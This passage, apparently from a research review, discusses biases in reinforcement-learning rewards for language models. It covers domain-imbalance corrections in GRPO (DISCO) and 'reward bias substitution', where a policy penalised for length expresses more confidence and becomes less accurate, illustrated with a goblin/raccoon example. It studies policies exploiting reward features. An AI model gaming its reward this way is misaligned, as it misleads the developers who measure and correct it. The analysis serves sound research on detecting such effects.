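A policy can also favour some domains even when every reward is correct. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for an exact match to the known answer and 0 otherwise, so there was no learned reward model to introduce bias. They varied only the mix of 4,000 training prompts, either balancing four domains (mathematics, factual questions, science questions and film reviews) or giving one of them 75% of the prompts.

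The policies usually did best in the domain with the most training prompts and slightly worse elsewhere. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B mostly on factual questions raised its accuracy on them from 14.9% to 16.6%, while its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 57.9% to 56.2%. GRPO compares answers within each prompt, but a domain with nine times as many prompts still contributes about nine times as many comparisons.

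To counter this, DISCO multiplies each reward by a domain weight,

w = log(1 + 1/p),

where p is the domain's share of the prompts. A domain with 75% of the prompts gets a weight of 0.85, and one with 8.3% gets 2.57. The larger domain's advantage in total weight therefore shrinks from about nine to one to about three to one. A second weight favours prompts that the policy often gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel both weights.

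DISCO had the highest average accuracy on five of six models. On four of them, it beat ordinary GRPO by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and on the fifth, Qwen3-0.6B, it raised accuracy from 36.5% to 40.9%. When most of that model's training prompts were factual questions, its accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6%. DISCO sometimes lowered accuracy in the majority domain. When most of the training prompts were mathematical, accuracy on the school problems dropped from 58.9% to 55.2%.

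The domain weight accounts for little of this on its own. In tests on three models, using it without the difficulty weight changed average accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points. So domain frequency may be only a modest problem at this scale, or the correction may be too weak.

If a policy trained with a reward model turns out better at cooking than at medicine, the cause could be bias in the reward model's scores or a larger number of cooking prompts in training. An investigator would have to match the number of prompts on each topic before blaming the reward model.

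### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Suppose a developer finds a biased feature and removes it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues show that the policy may then exploit a different feature, which they call **reward bias substitution**. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

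The experiment included four runs at each penalty weight (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

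This is a controlled result on trained policies, but it concerns length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also studied how length and flattery go together in the answers of eight language models, though they did not test topics. The mechanism could still apply to topics, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose a policy can describe a software fault using a goblin, a raccoon or no creature, and all three answers are equally good and equally likely at the start. The reward model scores them 2.4, 2.3 and 1.6. With β = 0.1, the best policy chooses the goblin 73% of the time and the raccoon 27%. If the developer removes the goblin's bonus, lowering its score to 1.6, the best policy chooses the raccoon 99.8% of the time.

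A test on a fixed set of answers could miss this. If the set contains goblins but no raccoons, the correction looks perfect, because the goblin bonus is gone and no other score has changed. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed test data can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the data. The trained policy writes different answers, and the test data contain too little information about them. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution.

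Correcting for answer-topic effects carries this risk because it changes which answer to a prompt scores highest, whereas in theory, removing an offset that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on answers from at least two policies, after best-of-n sampling or further training, and tracking several features besides the corrected one. For a topic bias, that would mean counting other subjects as well as the original one. OpenAI's list of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons partly does this, but those words came from data it collected before the fixes. OpenAI gives no counts for a model trained entirely after the fixes, where a subject that replaced the goblins would appear.
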